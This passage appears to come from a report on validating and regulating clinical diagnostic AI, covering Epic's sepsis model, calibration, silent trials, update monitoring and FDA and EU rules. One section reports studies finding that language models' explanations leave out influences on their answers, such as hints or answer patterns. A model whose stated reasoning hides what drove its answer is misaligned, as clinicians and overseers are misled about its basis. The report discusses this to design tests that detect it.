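One reason for the gap was that Epic's gold standard identified sepsis from billing codes, which the researchers considered imprecise, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Another was that the model used antibiotic orders as evidence. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so the model could score well by repeating that suspicion.

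Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured this effect on 77,582 hospital stays. They scored the model three times, each time discarding more of its later predictions:

| Predictions included | AUROC | Sepsis patients caught | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All predictions until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
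| Only those before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before doctors ordered any test or treatment for sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model did slightly worse than chance early on. Part of the drop may have come from having less information about each patient at that stage, but that was also when a warning would have been most useful to a doctor.

An inaccurate model can still help if staff respond to it well. Epic replied that several organizations had published evidence of benefits to patients, according to *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* in Becker's Hospital Review. In a small randomized trial at MetroHealth in Cleveland, published in 2022, emergency patients received antibiotics sooner when doctors and pharmacists saw the model's warnings. The trial supports using the warnings that way in that department, but it does not show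 that the model would help at Michigan.

### What changed in the second version

Epic released a new sepsis prediction model in 2022 that hospitals can train on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 visits to four health systems. They set the threshold at each site so that the model caught 60 percent of the sepsis cases in the analysis.

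| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the analysis | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The new model did better than the old one at every site, and its scores agreed with Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86. But hospitals still needed different thresholds. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37 instead of 14, the model would have missed many of the patients it caught.

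The last row of the table matters because the model is unreliable during the first hour unless a blood count is available. The researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. If they had counted these patients as missed, the model would have caught about 42 percent of Michigan's sepsis cases instead of 60 percent (0.60 × 0.70).

The choice of patients can also raise a model's score. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested the new model at Mass General Brigham and obtained an AUROC of 0.89. But two-thirds of the visits were by people the emergency department sent home, very few of whom had sepsis. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, for whom sepsis is harder to predict, the AUROC was 0.75.

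In August 2025, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using the new model, but more than 100 organizations still used the old one.

### Checking calibration

A system is well calibrated if the diagnoses it gives an 80 percent probability are right about 80 percent of the time. Pathfinder's simple Bayes version sometimes seemed too confident. The AUROC does not test calibration, because it depends only on the order of the scores.

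To check calibration, the hospital groups patients by the probability they received and compares each group's average probability with the share who had the disease. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the size of each group:

expected calibration error = the sum over all groups of (patients in the group / all patients) × |share with the disease − average stated probability|

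Suppose ten patients have an infection that may be dangerous. Five have an abnormal blood test, and two of those five have the dangerous form. Two invented systems estimate its probability:

| Blood test | Patients | Dangerous infections | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 5 | 2 (40%) | 4% | 40% |
| Normal | 5 | 0 | 2% | 2% |

System A is wrong by 36 percentage points in the first group and 2 in the second, so its calibration error is 19 points. System B's error is 1 point.

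Five patients are too few to check whether a system's stated probabilities are accurate. If two of the five have dangerous infections, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 85 percent. Checking a stated probability of 80 percent to within 5 points takes about 250 patients to whom the system gave that probability.

A low calibration error is not enough to make a system useful. A system that gave all ten patients a 20 percent probability would have an error of zero, since two of the ten have the dangerous form, but it would not help a doctor identify those two. Dutta and colleagues measured an error of 0.05, or 5 percentage points, which looks small but is larger than the share of their patients who had sepsis, 2.9 percent. They also warn that a score of 60 from Epic's model does not mean a 60 percent risk. A hospital that shows doctors such a score should either convert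 it into a tested probability or make clear that it is only a ranking.

### Weighting errors by harm

Pathfinder's builders measured the harm of each wrong diagnosis in micromorts, but a hospital can use a simpler scale. Suppose missing a dangerous infection does 100 units of harm and treating a harmless one as dangerous does 5. Treatment is then worthwhile when:

probability × 100 > (1 − probability) × 5

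This is true for any probability above about 4.8 percent. Applied to the ten patients, the rule gives these results:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients treated as dangerous | 0 | 5 |
| Correct decisions | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Dangerous infections missed | 2 | 0 |
| Harmless infections treated | 0 | 3 |
| Total harm | 200 | 15 |

System A is more accurate but does 13 times as much harm because it is poorly calibrated. It gives a probability of 4 percent, just below the cutoff, when the true probability is 40 percent.

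Doctors may disagree about whether a missed infection is five or 20 times as bad as a needless treatment. Decision curve analysis, which Dutta and colleagues used, repeats the calculation over a range of such ratios and compares the system with the policies of treating everyone and treating no one. A system that does no better than either policy at the ratios doctors consider reasonable has failed this step.

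### Trying the system with its users

Friedman's experiment with QMR and Iliad showed that doctors could drop correct diagnoses after consulting a program, so a hospital has to test the system together with its users. It can start with written cases, some with deliberately wrong advice. It is a warning sign if users follow the wrong advice, ignore the right advice or cannot explain what the system is for.

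The next stage is supervised use with a small number of patients. DECIDE-AI, a 2022 checklist for reporting studies at this stage, covers the users and their training, how often they agreed with the system, what errors occurred, and any changes to the system during the study. A buyer can ask the supplier for a study that reports these details.

TRIPOD+AI, published in 2024, is a 27-item checklist for reporting studies that develop or test prediction models. Both 2026 studies of Epic's new model followed it, so readers can see whom they excluded and how they defined sepsis. Checklists like this improve how studies are described but set no minimum for performance, so a supplier's compliance with one does not show that its product is good.

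### Running the system silently

In the Leeds trial of 1971, de Dombal's team kept the program's diagnoses from the doctors on the ward. Hospitals now call this a silent trial, in which the system runs on current patients and stores its answers, but nobody uses them in treatment.

Dutta and colleagues ran a silent trial of a sepsis model in nine hospitals from March to August 2024. The model scored patients every 15 minutes without sending alerts to nurses. At a threshold of 9, it caught 82 percent of sepsis cases, but staff would have had to evaluate about nine patients for each real case. Managers could learn this before turning the alerts on.

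The trial's results also depended heavily on the definition of sepsis. Dutta and colleagues applied three standard definitions to the same visits. One identified 5,832 cases and another 2,366, and the AUROC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94. A hospital should therefore choose its definition before it sees the results, or it may pick the one that makes the system look best.

A silent trial also gives a cleaner measurement than the hospital can get once doctors see the alerts. Doctors who see an alert may order more cultures and antibiotics, and those orders are part of one common definition of sepsis, so the alert could help create the record that appears to confirm it. Wong, Currey and colleagues noted this risk in their own study, which began after the new model was in use, although the recorded rate of sepsis did not change significantly.

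The signs of failure in a silent trial are more alerts than staff could answer, alerts that come after doctors have already acted, and gaps in the data that were not present in earlier tests. The trial cannot show whether doctors would respond well to the alerts.

### Monitoring and rechecking after updates

QMR's developers regularly reran old cases to catch errors that their changes had introduced. A hospital that uses a language model should keep a set of local cases, hidden from the supplier, and rerun them after every update.

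A test of an updated diagnostic system should compare the old and new versions case by case as well as by total score. Suppose the old version is right in 160 of 200 cases and the new one in 164. The update might have corrected 16 errors and introduced 12 new ones. If the new errors include missed heart attacks, the update could do more harm than good despite the higher total.

Between updates, the hospital can track the number of alerts, the system's calibration and the share of its advice that doctors follow. Dutta and colleagues calculated the AUROC each week and found no decline, though they watched an unchanged model for less than six months. If any of these figures changes suddenly, the hospital should investigate, and someone needs the authority to switch the system off during the investigation.

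In the United States, the maker of an authorized medical device ordinarily needs a new FDA review before making a change that could significantly affect safety. Since December 2022, the law has let the maker submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the intended changes, the tests each must pass and the possible risks. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without another review. The FDA issued final guidance on such plans for AI devices in December 2024.

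This type of plan suits a sepsis model that its maker retrains every year on new records. It is harder to write for a product built on another company's language model, because the product's maker may not know what will change.

### Whether a doctor can check the reasons

Doctors could ask MYCIN why it had requested a piece of information or how it had reached a conclusion, and it displayed the rules it had used. MYCIN calculated its conclusions from those same rules, so the display was an accurate account of the calculation. A doctor who disagreed with a rule could discount the advice.

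A language model can also give reasons, but these are generated text and may leave out what influenced the answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models example questions in which the right option was always A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when A was wrong, and their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave models hints about the answer. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet relied on a hint, its stated reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time.

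A hospital cannot assume that a model's explanation includes everything that influenced the diagnosis, although newer models may give more complete explanations. It can test for omissions by adding a referring doctor's mistaken guess to some cases and checking whether the diagnosis changes without the explanation mentioning the guess. It can also remove the finding that the explanation describes as decisive. If the diagnosis and its stated confidence stay the same, that finding was probably not decisive.

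The reasons a model gives can be useful even if they do not show how it reached its answer. A doctor can check whether the patient has the findings the model lists and whether the guidelines it cites are described accurately. This tests whether the evidence supports the recommendation, which is what the doctor most needs to know. Checking the reasons will not reveal a disease the model omitted, and it takes time that a doctor may not have in an emergency.

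### The American rules

The FDA's early policy relied on the doctor to catch a program's mistakes. In a 1987 draft, the agency proposed to leave decision software largely unregulated if a competent person could intervene before the software affected a patient. The proposal resembled the "learned intermediary" idea in product liability law, under which a drug company's duty is to warn the doctor, who then decides what is right for the patient. The FDA never finalized the draft and withdrew it in 2005.

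Congress wrote a similar principle into the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. Decision software is exempt from device regulation if it meets four conditions:

- It does not analyze medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns such as a heart tracing.
- It works with medical information, such as symptoms, test results and published guidelines.
- It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional.
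- It enables the professional to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that the professional does not rely primarily on the software.

The FDA revised its interpretation of these conditions on January 6, 2026, and issued a corrected version on January 29. The guidance is not legally binding, but it shows how the agency intends to treat different products:

| Software | FDA's position |
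|---|---|
| Gives a doctor a list of possible diagnoses based on symptoms and test results | Exempt, if the doctor can review the basis |
| Gives a doctor one recommendation because only one is clinically appropriate | Technically a device, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the rules if the software meets the other conditions |
| Analyzes a scanned slide or an X-ray | Device |
| Alerts hospital staff to possible sepsis | Device |
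| Recommends a diagnosis or treatment to a patient | Device, though other FDA policies may reduce or remove the requirements |

By these standards, DXplain would probably be exempt, and so would Pathfinder when a pathologist described the slide in words. A program that read the slide itself would be a device. Pathfinder might lose the exemption if it were used during an operation, because the FDA does not think doctors can properly review advice on urgent decisions. People are more likely to over-rely on automated suggestions when they have little time.

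The FDA has authorized at least one sepsis tool, a different product from Epic's. *Could an Effective AI Sepsis Tool Soon Be Widely Commercially Available?* (Healthcare Innovation, 2024) describes it.

The independent review condition is the hardest to apply to a language model. The FDA gives the example of software, trained on 100,000 cases, that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. It counts as a device because the doctor cannot tell which information it used or which factors most influenced its advice. A language model can write a fluent justification for its answer, but if the justification leaves out what actually influenced that answer, the doctor has reviewed only part of the basis.

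The 2026 revision is more lenient than the 2022 version, which treated software that gave a single specific answer as a device. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, welcome the clearer disclosure rules but ask whether the FDA put innovation ahead of patient safety. They note that the agency made the changes without seeking public comment, and that risk scores can endanger patients if nobody has validated them properly. Sheppard Mullin's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026) reports that the FDA withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software the day after it issued the revision.

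An exemption means that the maker did not need the FDA's permission to sell the product. A hospital therefore cannot infer anything about the product's accuracy from the exemption, and is left to do more of the testing itself.

Rules specific to generative AI, which includes language models, are still at an early stage. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on how to assess the risks of devices that use generative AI, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterward. Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that the paper drew hundreds of comments. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI is among the agency's guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

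### The European rules

The European Union has no equivalent exemption for software whose reasoning a doctor can review. Its Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, generally requires an independent body to assess software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions. The requirements are stricter if an error could cause serious harm or death. Transitional rules let some older software stay on the market until the end of 2028.

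The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, including risk management, record keeping and human oversight. AI is generally high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs an independent assessment. These duties were due to apply to medical devices from August 2, 2027, but amendments that came into force in July 2026 moved the date to August 2, 2028, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* explains that the delay gives time to prepare the necessary standards.

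The amendments also narrow the definition of a safety component to AI that could endanger people or property, though this may change little for diagnostic software that is itself the medical device. More relief could come from a provision that, according to Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI*, lets the EU limit AI Act requirements that overlap with those for medical devices.

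A hospital buying a system in late 2026 can therefore expect it to comply with the Medical Device Regulation, but not yet with the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

### The cost of delay

Strict requirements can also harm patients by keeping useful tools from them. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that badly designed rules could delay access and discourage investment. The Chamber represents device makers, who would gain from lighter rules, but the concern is reasonable. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) recounts that critics of the FDA's 2022 guidance, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, argued that it imposed conditions that were not in the law.

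Epic's sepsis model provides evidence both for testing locally before use and for releasing updates without a long review. Hospitals used the first version for about three years before the Michigan study showed how poorly it worked there, and they could have found the problem earlier with a local test. But the second version was better at all four health systems in the 2026 study. If every update had needed a long review, more hospitals would have stayed with the worse version.

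Speed matters even more for language models, because a company may replace a model before a large trial of it is finished. Requiring a trial like Penda's for every version would leave clinics with outdated models. Going without a tool also has disadvantages, especially for clinicians who have no senior colleague to ask.

The steps differ greatly in effort and risk, so a hospital does not need to repeat all of them for every new version. Each time, it can rerun the stored cases, which may take only hours, and run a silent trial, which puts no patient at risk. It can save randomized trials for the first use of a system and for major changes in how doctors work with it. If a supplier will not let the hospital run even the stored cases before an update takes effect, the hospital has good reason to refuse the product.
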